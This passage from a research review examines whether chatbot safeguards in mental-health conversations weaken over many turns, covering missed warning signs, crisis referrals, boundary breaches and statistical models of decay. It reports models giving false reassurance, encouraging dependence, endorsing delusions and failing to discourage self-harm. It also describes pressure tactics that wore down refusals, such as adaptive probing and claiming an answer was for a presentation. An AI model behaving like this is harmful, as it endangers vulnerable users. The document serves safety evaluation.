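No human took part in these debates. A person has a purpose, changes the subject when bored and eventually stops, so a real conversation may never reach the region where two models' replies settle. Ko and Geiping also subtracted the average embedding for each topic before comparing replies, so they measured style more than subject. They did not test refusals or referrals. The results make it plausible that a flattering model would pull a user toward flattery too, but testing this would require an experiment with people.

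### Warning signs spread over an ordinary chat

The best evidence on missed warning signs comes from *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers wrote a 21-turn conversation (a turn is one message and its reply) in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. They made nine scenarios from it, each with five added remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at a mild, moderate or serious level. One of the depression remarks was "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

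In the concentrated version, all five remarks came in the message at turn 21. In the dispersed version, one remark came at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two community mental health support workers independently rated how strongly a chatbot should respond at turn 21, on a scale from no acknowledgment to putting the person's safety before the task. They wanted at least a gentle suggestion of support in every case. A reply met the standard for a scenario if it was at least as strong as the lower of their two ratings.

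| Model | Met the standard, concentrated | Met the standard, dispersed | Suggested any support, concentrated | Suggested any support, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |

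Both versions contained the same everyday requests and ended at the same turn, so the number of turns and the changes of subject can't explain the gap. The models responded more weakly because the remarks were dispersed. Peart and colleagues had lightly edited the concentrated remarks to read as one message, but the gap remained in all six models with the original wording. The support workers' expectations, by contrast, hardly changed between versions. Only one of them, in one scenario, expected a weaker response to dispersed remarks.

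Failure to connect the remarks may not explain the whole gap, because the dispersed version also changed the model's earlier replies. A model that had ignored four remarks might have imitated those earlier replies, which were still in its context. A model that had already suggested support at turns 6 and 11 might have had reason not to repeat the suggestion at turn 21. Peart and colleagues scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that raised the concern earlier could still be scored as failing. Scoring every reply would show how often this happened.

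Four models met the standard in only 26% to 59% of conversations even when all five remarks appeared together, so spreading the remarks out was not the only problem. None of the remarks stated a crisis outright, and models often do worse with indirect signs. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

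*Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2025) suggests that more information doesn't necessarily help a model assess someone's condition. In simulated mental-health conversations, the reasoning model R1 was 29.6% less accurate on difficult diagnoses when the person had sent 10 to 15 messages instead of 5. Its ratings for handling the severity of the condition also fell by 6.7%. These results measure skill rather than safety, and the longer conversations may have involved harder cases.

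### Change of subject or missed signs

The evidence points more to missed signs than to the change of subject. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless exchange on the same topic made models more reluctant. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, working up to a cybersecurity request in stages also made most models more reluctant. Neither experiment supports the idea that a gradual approach makes a model more compliant, although both used scripted histories much shorter than the conversations in the lawsuits.

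A more direct comparison would use a final message that is alarming on its own, such as the runner's question about a leg that hurts at night. Researchers would send it in a new conversation, after a gradual change of subject, and after an abrupt one, with the same amount of earlier text in the last two cases. A weaker response after the gradual change than after the abrupt one would show that the way the subject changes matters. To test whether the model misses warning signs, they would end the same conversations with a question that is alarming only in light of earlier messages.

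Models can use earlier information when it affects the task, such as the vehicle's height in the *DailySafe* garage test. Lost sleep and missed meals matter to the person but don't affect a request for a pasta recipe, so to address them the model has to raise a subject the user hasn't asked about.

Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' written guidelines may affect whether a model does this. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should volunteer information that a user would want and protect the user's interests. Under OpenAI's, the assistant must never override what the user or developer has asked for. The experiment can't show that these guidelines caused the difference, and both Claude models also did worse with dispersed remarks. Peart and colleagues propose running one model with two system prompts, one instructing it to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other to help only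 with the request.

They also propose having the model summarize any remarks about the user's wellbeing and include the summary in the context for each reply. This would bring scattered signs together, as the concentrated message did. It could also make the model overreact to a single late night, so they recommend testing it on conversations with mild remarks that, even together, don't indicate a problem.

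OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its models had improved at connecting signals over time. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July through the API, with reasoning turned off and without ChatGPT's system prompt or classifiers, so ChatGPT users may see better results.

People also overlook accumulating signs. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis that found six domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. Some police assessments had covered only the incident that officers were called to. Practitioners now use checklists that add up many indicators. The law in England and Wales treats controlling behavior toward a partner as a crime only when it is repeated or continuous.

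A similar approach can track a chatbot's replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim et al., 2026) defines eight behaviors, such as claiming emotions, promising unconditional agreement and asking users to stay because the chatbot needs them. A long run of affectionate replies may be harmful even if a single one is not. The system uses an inexpensive classifier to select suspicious replies and an LLM judge to check them. On replies that a person had labeled, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviors.

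When Akpinar and colleagues applied the system to *DelusionEval*, these behaviors appeared in neighboring replies far more often than by chance. This is consistent with a pattern that builds up, but the user's messages could also have prompted the same behavior several times in a row. The system analyzes only the chatbot's replies, so it would miss a user's scattered signs of distress if the chatbot answered each request normally. In the runner's case, those replies would contain a training plan, some stretches and a target pace.

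Morrin and colleagues point out that some signs that a user is deteriorating don't appear in the transcript. People can lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from others even when it writes nothing overtly unsafe, and two people in very different states of mind can write similar messages. The researchers recommend assessing users as well as transcripts, for example by asking them after a short conversation how certain they feel of a belief and how strongly they want to continue, and by recording how they sleep that night.

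## Crisis referrals across a mental-health conversation

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, so a reply that suits someone's first message may be inadequate for their fifth. As the danger grows, a chatbot should recognize it, ask how immediate it is, refer the person to help, and urge them more strongly to seek it. Some researchers have counted these steps at each turn of a conversation. Others have scored how risky the replies were overall, which doesn't show whether the chatbot kept referring the person to help.

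### What an adequate reply does at each stage

Before testing any model, Liu and colleagues had three specialists agree on a standard. The specialists worked in psychiatry, in clinical psychology or suicide prevention, and in research on public or digital mental health. For every user message, they decided whether the reply should recognize a risk, whether to ask about safety, and how urgent its advice had to be. The table shows how the risk grew over the five messages and roughly what an adequate reply does at each stage.

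| User message | What it reveals | What an adequate reply does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General distress | Responds to the distress, with no need for a crisis message |
| 2 | Circumstances that make the person more vulnerable | Offers support and leaves room for the person to say more |
| 3 | The first meaningful sign of suicide risk | Recognizes the possible risk and asks directly about suicidal thoughts |
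| 4 | Clear risk, or doubt about immediate safety | Asks whether the person is safe now and urges prompt professional support |
| 5 | Acute danger | Urges emergency or crisis help at once and advises the person not to stay alone |

At the last stage, the reply had to recommend immediate help whether or not it also asked a question, because a question alone would have delayed help.

Clinicians take similar steps with young people, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the text-message support service Crisis Text Line. Clinicians assess how severe and imminent the risk is, connect people at high risk to emergency services, provide crisis resources and encourage contact with parents or other trusted adults. They may also work with the person to write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping, people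 to contact and ways to limit access to lethal means.

### When a missing hotline number is not a failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a user the 988 number, and two messages later the user writes that they called but hung up. Repeating the number would add little, since it is still on the screen. It would be more useful to ask what happened on the call, whether the person is safe now and who could come over. These questions continue the referral even though they don't include a hotline number.

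Measuring safety by the share of replies that include a hotline number can make a chatbot look worse as a conversation gets longer, even if it has done nothing wrong. If a chatbot gave the number in two of its first five replies and followed up in the next ten without repeating it, the share would fall from 40% after five replies to 13% after fifteen.

Giving a crisis line number may also achieve less than researchers assume. Zuromski and colleagues call crisis resources a bare minimum, though they note that many studies treat them as evidence of an appropriate reply. In interviews they cite with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. Another study they cite tested 29 chatbots and found that most gave emergency resources, but often with inaccurate details.

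Outside chatbots, some evidence supports gently challenging a person's reluctance to seek help, for example by finding out what is stopping them and giving information about that obstacle. According to Zuromski and colleagues, no one has tested whether chatbots can do this well. They also suggest a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects a user in crisis directly to a human counselor so that they don't have to make the call alone.

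A missing referral is a failure if the danger has grown and the advice has not become more urgent, or if the chatbot returns to ordinary conversation while the person is still at risk. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests for the second failure. A scripted user turns down referrals, and a judge model checks whether each reply still contains one and, separately, whether it asks a safety question. If a reply only asks a safety question, the scripted user answers ambivalently, which gives the chatbot another chance to refer. This distinguishes a chatbot that is still checking on the person from one that has returned to ordinary conversation.

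### Breaches of professional boundaries

*The Slow Drift of Support*, published in January 2026, tested whether models overstep the limits of a supportive conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote profiles of 50 fictional patients and played them in conversations of up to 20 turns, each a message and its reply. A model could breach the limits by promising that nothing would go wrong, taking on the role of a professional, encouraging dependence, confirming a harmful belief, approving of self-harm or giving direct medical advice.

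The researchers applied two kinds of pressure. In static progression, the patient followed a prepared path from everyday worries to more difficult requests, regardless of what the model replied. In adaptive probing, GPT-5.2 checked each reply for signs that the model was softening and used the next message to exploit them.

| Model | Conversations with a breach, static | Average turn of first breach, static | Average turn of first breach, adaptive |
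|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98.0% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78.0% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive probing caused breaches in 88% of conversations, about the same share as static progression, but in half as many turns. It often took only four or five. The averages count only conversations with a breach, so they exclude the roughly 19 of 150 static-progression conversations that reached turn 20 without one.

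The figure of 9.21 turns partly reflects the scripts. One patient, a 24-year-old barista, spends the first six rounds on café work, tips and trouble with a roommate, topics on which a model is unlikely to overstep. The average may therefore reflect when the patients began to press more than how long the models stayed cautious. Comparing responses to the same difficult request at turn 3 and turn 9 would separate these two effects.

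False certainty was the most common type of breach, accounting for 56.5% under static progression and 48.5% under adaptive probing. Every breach with patients who had panic disorder was of this type. Models took on a professional role in 20.5% of breaches and encouraged dependence in 12.1%. In one conversation, a man who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system asked Gemini to be his private sponsor, and it agreed to a "nightly, strict, and confidential" arrangement.

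False certainty can undermine a referral, because someone just told they will definitely be fine has less reason to call a doctor. It can also worsen anxiety. The researchers point out that repeated reassurance relieves panic or obsessive worry only briefly and weakens a person's ability to tolerate uncertainty.

The study doesn't count referrals or treat a missing one as a breach. Each conversation ended at its first breach, so a model could not correct itself or refer the person afterward. GPT-5.2 served as patient, planner and judge, although the researchers reviewed the logs for 20 of the patients by hand. The patients pushed the models toward a breach, which makes the test harsher than most conversations with people seeking comfort.

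### Concerning behavior by turn

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in a journal in August 2026, covers a wider range of users. The researchers ran 810 conversations, three for each combination of nine models and 30 simulated users, with a median length of eight turns. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores for concerning behavior rose as conversations went on, especially when the simulated user sought dependence or glorification. They rose more steeply when the user was vulnerable to mania or psychosis than when the user had depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment that leads people to seek reassurance). Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some deteriorated gradually, some went wrong after the first turn, and some recovered.

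The judge scored each message and reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so a longer context can't have made its scoring stricter. However, it can miss problems caused by repetition, such as reassurance that is harmless the first time but not the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulated users with instructions to provoke a safety failure, and it could end a conversation once it had succeeded. When the researchers continued those conversations to ten turns, the results hardly changed.

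Two further experiments tested what caused the concerning replies. The researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of 482 conversations, and then changed one message:

- They rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the model reply again. The new reply was much less concerning than a reply to the original message.
- They rewrote the concerning reply itself to be safer and continued the conversation. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured.

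Dividing each reported *t* statistic by the square root of the number of conversations puts the immediate effects on a common scale. The calmer user message improved the next reply by about 1.7 standard deviations (38.29 / √482), and the safer chatbot reply improved it by about 0.4 (9.33 / √482). The user's latest message mattered more than the model's previous reply, but the effect of the safer reply supports the idea that models imitate their earlier replies and suggests that one good reply can have lasting benefits.

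Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, which left little room for it to get worse during a conversation. Its score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 played the users and judged the replies, but was still the lowest. To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of replies. The correlation between the judge's ratings and a doctor's (0.49) was slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors' ratings (0.41), which shows how much opinions differ about a single exchange.

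One of the 13 mental-health scales covers inappropriate replies to self-harm, but the main score measures general risk. So a rising score could mean that the chatbot stopped referring people to help, or that it still gave a hotline number while praising a manic user's plans.

A rating for a whole conversation can also hide missing referrals. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) labels whether each reply in a simulated 20-turn crisis recognizes the risk and provides safety resources. But it rates the whole conversation "Green" if no reply was harmful, even if none was protective. According to the paper, this rating does not necessarily mean the crisis support was adequate.

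### Referrals as suicide risk grows

Liu and colleagues counted crisis referrals and recorded when each one came. In July and August 2026, they tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Human raters looked for an appropriate intervention, defined as a clear step toward outside help that was urgent enough for the situation and came with no major safety error.

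Each model received the same user messages in three ways: each message alone in a new conversation (isolated), all messages so far in a single prompt with an instruction to consider them (reconstructed), and one message at a time in an ordinary conversation (continuous). Each condition included 24 combinations of model and message sequence. The table shows the share of combinations in which the model had intervened appropriately by each point in the sequence.

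| Result | Isolated | Reconstructed | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate intervention by message 3 | 4.2% | 45.8% | 4.2% |
| By message 4 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 41.7% |
| By message 5 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 54.2% |
| Intervention by the specialists' deadline | 41.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Replies that adequately recognized the risk | 65.3% | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Replies that asked directly about safety | 47.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
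| Steps at which advice became less urgent as risk rose | 13.5% | 5.2% | 12.5% |

In ordinary conversations, models had intervened appropriately in only about half the cases by the time the user was in acute danger. Even with the whole history, they did little better than when they saw each message alone. The same models could often respond earlier when a reconstructed prompt gave them the same disclosures and an instruction to consider them.

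The models differed widely. Doubao's rate of timely intervention was 87.5 percentage points lower in continuous conversations than with reconstructed prompts, and Gemini's was 37.5 points lower. ChatGPT's was 12.5 points higher, a difference of one of its eight sequences. With so few sequences, only Doubao's gap was statistically significant.

These failures were mostly late or missing interventions. In each condition, the number of cases with an appropriate intervention at message 5 equals the number that had received one at any point, so no case that met the full standard earlier had fallen below it by the final crisis. Advice did sometimes become less urgent between two messages. Five messages may be too few for a model to stop intervening adequately.

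The user's messages were fixed, so a model that asked "Are you safe right now?" might receive a reply that ignored the question. A real person might have answered and received help sooner, or been put off by the question and stopped writing. Liu and colleagues also did not score the 15 crisis notices they recorded that the apps displayed separately, so users may have seen more referrals than the scores reflect.

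Models that catch more crises may also raise more false alarms. In the sequences about severe distress without suicide risk, models wrongly identified a risk of suicide or self-harm in 21.7% of replies to reconstructed prompts, 18.3% in continuous conversations and 11.7% in isolated ones. The differences were not statistically conclusive. Liu and colleagues warn that excessive crisis messages can interrupt what a person is trying to say and weaken trust.

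### Referrals with and without delusions

*Lost in Delusion*, from June 2026, tracked referrals over 16 turns. A simulated user moved from casual conversation to mild distress, moderate distress, and finally thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The researchers paired each conversation in which the user held a delusion with one that had the same pattern of distress but no delusion. At every turn, a judge model recorded whether the reply directed the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

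In conversations without delusions, referrals became more frequent as the user's distress grew. The proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, began to refer users during mild distress and did so in nearly every reply by the moderate phase. The four open models made few referrals until the user expressed thoughts of harm, when their referral rates rose sharply. When referrals come this late, a person may hear about help only once they are in danger.

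Delusions widened this gap between models. Claude referred the user in 67% of replies at the first sign of mild distress and in nearly all replies by turn 8, while OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B stayed near zero for most of the conversation. In the last phase, OLMo referred the user in 8.3% of replies, compared with 37.2% without delusions. Qwen referred the user at least once during this phase in 11% of conversations with delusions and 37% of those without. Llama-3.1-8B also referred delusional users less often, but the larger Llama-3.3-70B and the two proprietary models referred them more often.

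The smaller models did detect the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, each model chose the highest available level, "Moderate", in at least 88% of the final turns, whether or not the conversation involved a delusion. But a model could detect that someone was suffering and still treat self-harm as spiritually meaningful, because it had accepted the user's beliefs. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer referrals in delusional conversations (−0.44) and slightly more in the others (+0.26).

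Asking the model to assess distress before it replied raised the odds of a referral (odds ratio 1.88). Asking it to assess delusions and write guidance for itself had a similar effect (1.91). Having it summarize the conversation first lowered the odds (0.61), possibly because the summary repeated the delusion. These tests covered only the four open models. Each simulated user responded to what the model wrote, so later messages could differ between conditions.

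The researchers also varied how long the user spent in each phase. Moderate distress began at turn 5, 9 or 11, depending on the schedule, and the schedule made almost no difference to the average results. This is some evidence that models don't respond worse to moderate distress just because it comes several turns later. The test can't show the same for a crisis, because thoughts of harm always came in the last four turns.

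These results don't contradict the rising risk scores in the adversarial tests. A chatbot has more reason to refer users who reveal more distress, but it also has more chances to do harm when users press it for agreement or dependence, and it can refer a user and do harm in the same reply. However, none of these conversations lasted more than 20 turns, and in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm when given 350 extra messages of history.

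### Tests of teenagers' conversations

The clearest claim that safeguards weaken in teenagers' conversations comes from *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists. It found that chatbots often gave suitable, scripted replies to clear mental-health prompts in short exchanges, but in longer conversations they missed warning signs, became distracted, and their performance "degraded dramatically". Common Sense Media asked companies to fix this "guardrail degradation".

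Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) reported that the group worked with a mental-health laboratory at Stanford Medicine to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testing took four months and involved thousands of exchanges. The researchers used teen versions and parental controls where available, according to Dataconomy's *Why your lonely teenager should never trust ChatGPT with their mental health* (2025). This setup is closer to what teenagers see than a test through the API.

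Common Sense Media's main finding about long conversations supports a general decline in quality, but it doesn't include referral rates for early and late replies, so it can't show how much of that decline was in referrals. Zuromski and colleagues add that most chatbots provided crisis resources when testers imitated the way teenagers disclose suicide risk, and that newer models had improved at responding to explicit statements. The main weakness was in responding to hints spread over several messages, as in the tests by Peart and colleagues.

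Two of the companies objected to the report, according to Education Week (2025). Meta said the testing came before it introduced important updates for teenagers. The other company said the assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, including local crisis hotlines and notifications to parents. These features could help a teenager even when the chatbot's reply did not, so a full assessment would need to cover both the features and the replies.

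In May 2026, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists published a test of five apps sold specifically for therapy. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions. It rates one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk and finds that therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, so a mental-health label does not guarantee better crisis replies.

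Zuromski and colleagues summarize several other tests with simulated teenagers, which measure different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old and found harmful content in 44% of replies. When the chatbot refused a question and testers said the answer was for a presentation or a friend, it often complied. This test measured refusals and harmful content more than referrals. In another study, a fictional girl wrote that she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. One study that counted referrals found that companion chatbots, which are designed for emotional connection, gave fewer of them to teenagers in crisis than general chatbots did.

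None of the studies in the review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, and nearly all the standards for a good reply were set by adults, who may misjudge what helps. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a newer test with simulated teenagers in multi-turn conversations, notes that adolescents often fear that a provider they confide in will call their parents. It also cites evidence that models may become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation deepens.

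A chatbot that immediately tells a teenager to talk to their parents may end the conversation before it learns how serious the danger is. For some teenagers, the parents are part of the danger, and Zuromski and colleagues want research on whether chatbots can identify such cases. A test that gives credit for any mention of a parent could favor replies that put some teenagers at greater risk. A better test would also accept a referral to another trusted adult and check whether the chatbot asked if the teenager was safe at home.

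## The shape and steepness of the decline

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure even if the model's safety behavior stays constant, because every reply is another chance to fail. Suppose each reply has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. Then 9.6% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.99^10), as do 63% of 100-turn conversations. Safety behavior decays only if the per-turn failure rate rises during the conversation.

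Starting a new chat reduces risk if the model's safeguards decay during a conversation, because it restores the lower starting failure rate. It does not help if the failure rate is constant and risk grows only through exposure. At a constant 1% per turn, ten conversations of ten turns carry the same 63% risk of at least one failure as one conversation of 100 turns. Even without decay, a model that fails in one reply out of a thousand would fail at least once in 78% of conversations with 1,500 replies, so a dangerous reply somewhere in a very long transcript is weak evidence that the safeguards had weakened.

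### Survival and per-turn failure

Let *T* be the turn at which a conversation has its first failure. The per-turn failure rate *h* and the survival curve *S* are

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t*, given that *T* ≥ *t*)

*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

To estimate *h*(*t*), researchers divide the number of conversations that first fail at turn *t* by the number that reached turn *t* without a failure. For example, if there are 100 conversations at the start, *h*(1) is the number that fail at turn 1 divided by 100.

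| Turn | Reached this turn with no failure | First failure here | Ended here without failure | Per-turn failure rate | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 35 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 17 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 10% | 81% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 65% |

The number of failures barely changes from turn to turn, but fewer conversations remain, so the per-turn failure rate quadruples. That rise is the decay, whereas a constant 5% rate would still have lowered survival to 81% after four turns through exposure alone. The survival curve gives 65%, lower than the 84% implied by 16 failures in 100 conversations, because most conversations ended before the riskier turns.

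Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of eight older models. The task was a 20-step version of the marshmallow test, in which a model could take a small reward at any step or wait for a larger one at the end, and taking the small reward counted as failure. This has little to do with safety, but the statistical model would suit safety data too:

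log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = α(*t*) + effects of the model and the test conditions

Here α(*t*) is a separate baseline for each step. If it is level, the survival curve falls because longer runs have more chances to fail, and if it rises, the models are becoming more likely to fail as the run continues. In these runs the failure rate apparently fell. About 6.2% of runs failed at the first step and 17.6% had failed by the end, an average of only 0.7% per step after the first. The survival curve kept falling even though the risk at each later step averaged about a ninth of its starting value.

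Published averages sometimes allow a rough check for decay. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, models breached professional limits within 20 turns in 87.3% of conversations with scripted patients and 88% with patients who adapted to the model. A constant rate of about 10% per turn would produce either total, with the first breach at about turn 7 on average. With scripted patients, the actual average was turn 9.2, later than expected at a constant rate. With adaptive patients, it was turn 4.6, which suggests that the risk was highest early on. The later breaches with scripted patients may only reflect easy early topics, since a rising rate shows decay only if the requests are equally difficult throughout.

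### Slopes from published figures

Few safety studies report per-turn failure rates. Most report an average score at two or three lengths, and dividing the change in score by the added length gives a slope.

In *DelusionEval*, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the history was 350 messages longer, or 3.2 percentage points per 100 messages. The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation can't inflate this figure, because Moore and colleagues scored each reply separately. The slope is imprecise, though. If the 41.1% came from 100 replies, sampling error alone would allow any slope from about 0 to 6 points. The paper's regression, which also covers discouraging violence, gives a similar slope of 4 points.

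Nicholls and colleagues scored replies to Lee from 0 to 3 after 0, 50 and 116 turns of history. The table shows the change per turn in each interval. The *p*-values come from the paper and are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Model and score | Turns 0 to 50 | Turns 50 to 116 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | +0.015 (*p* = 0.032) | +0.009 (*p* = 0.307) |
| GPT-4o, safety | −0.008 (*p* = 0.124) | −0.002 (*p* = 1.000) |
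| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | +0.017 (*p* = 0.018) | −0.005 (*p* = 1.000) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | +0.020 (*p* = 0.001) | about level (*p* = 0.922) |

GPT-5.2 Instant became safer more quickly than GPT-4o became riskier during the first 50 turns. No change after turn 50 was statistically significant, including the drop in Claude's safety score, but the study was too small to show that the models had stopped changing.

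The slopes for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o aren't directly comparable. The slope of 3.2 points is an increase in the share of replies that fell short of a fixed standard, while 0.015 is an increase in average severity. Average severity can rise because every reply gets slightly worse or because a few get much worse, and these would change the share of failing replies by different amounts. The added text also differed, with one set coming from several people's real conversations and the other from a single story that grew steadily more extreme.

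The two curves also start at different conversation lengths. Before any messages were added, GPT-5.4 already had up to 20 messages of history, while GPT-4o had none. If most of the change happens in the first few dozen messages, as it apparently did for GPT-5.2 Instant, the *DelusionEval* curve would miss part of it. To compare the slopes directly, researchers would have to give both models the same histories and score the replies the same way.

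Both slopes are shallow compared with the decline that deliberate pressure can cause. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a second model kept pursuing a harmful request, as few ordinary users would, and the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to as low as 15% after about 50 replies.

Compliance with written rules can also fall quickly without any pressure. In Gamage's test, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20% between turns 5 and 25, an average of 2.7 percentage points per turn. That is many times steeper than GPT-5.4's decline, though both the models and the tasks differed.

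### Older and newer models

With Lee's history, GPT-4o's safety declined, GPT-5.2 Instant's improved, and Grok 4.1 Fast's barely changed. Grok's stability isn't reassuring, though, because it was already the riskiest model with no history.

Some evidence suggests that safety behavior declines less in newer models. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41 percentage points lower in multi-turn conversations than on single messages. The gap was 21 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 13 for Opus 4.5. The three models were released within a few months of each other. OpenAI's October 2025 chart apparently showed a similar improvement between two versions of GPT-5.

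The trend may not be steady, though. GPT-5.4 got worse with longer histories in *DelusionEval*, while GPT-5.2 Instant, released about three months earlier, got better with Lee's. The histories were too different to tell whether GPT-5.4 handles long conversations worse than the older model.

Moore and colleagues tested many more models with conversation histories of up to 20 messages. The table shows how often some of these models discouraged self-harm and how often they endorsed a delusion, with each behavior measured on a separate set of histories.

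| Model | Discouraged self-harm | Endorsed a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 32.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 62.3% |

OpenAI's models endorsed delusions more often after GPT-4 Turbo, but far less often by GPT-5.4. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm most often, though it was the smallest and oldest. More reasoning before each reply didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors 2.6 points less often with high reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

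These scores measure how safe each model is at one length, so they don't show how fast it declines. Longer histories are expensive to test, and Moore and colleagues ran them only on GPT-5.4, which accounted for 28 of their 45 runs and $1,854 of the $3,479 total cost. Even with 350 added messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 58.9% of replies, more often than any other developer's model did with the short histories. A model that declines can therefore still be safer late in a conversation than another model is near the start.

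GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and no one appears to have published a safety curve over hundreds of messages for a newer model.

### A sudden turn

Individual conversations may decline abruptly even when the average declines smoothly. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, argue that a model's output flips from good to bad at a point that a formula can predict. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) applied the idea to a single response that goes wrong partway through. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) extended it to whole conversations. The journal *Patterns* published their work on 8 October 2026.

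Their starting point is that a model turns text into vectors, and attention blends the vectors of everything said so far into one. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes this blend as a compass needle. The model gives whichever answer the needle points toward more strongly. A simplified version, which leaves out the different weights that attention gives to each part of the text, shows how the flip happens. Let *P* be the vector for the question and the earlier conversation, *B* a desirable answer and *D* an undesirable one. After *n* desirable answers the needle is *P* + *nB*, and the model flips when

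(*P* + *nB*) · *D* > (*P* + *nB*) · *B*

Solving for *n* gives the tipping point:

*n*\* = *P* · (*B* − *D*) / *B* · (*D* − *B*)

The Korean newspaper article *물리학자들, 고교수학으로 AI가 ‘악마’로 돌변하는 순간 찾았다* (유, 2026) compares this to a bank balance. The top of the fraction is the margin in favor of good answers, and the bottom is the amount each good answer withdraws. If *P* = (0, 10), *B* = (2, 1) and *D* = (4, 0), the margin is 10 and each good answer withdraws 3, so the model gives four good answers and then a bad one. The margin shrinks steadily, but the user sees no change until it runs out.

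A good answer (*B*) can make a model more likely to give a bad one (*D*) if the model represents the two as similar in meaning. If it doesn't, *B* · (*D* − *B*) is negative, each good answer makes further good answers more likely, and the model never switches to bad ones. If the earlier conversation already favors the bad answer, the model switches immediately. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports that a model can also switch from undesirable to desirable output, and that the forecast has to be recalculated at every turn as the conversation changes.

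If Johnson and Huo are right, each conversation goes wrong suddenly, but the average over many conversations can still decline gradually. For example, if these failures are spread evenly over turns 1 to 100, the share of conversations that have gone wrong rises by one percentage point per turn. The smooth averages in other studies therefore neither support nor refute their claim. Testing it would require scoring every reply in individual conversations.

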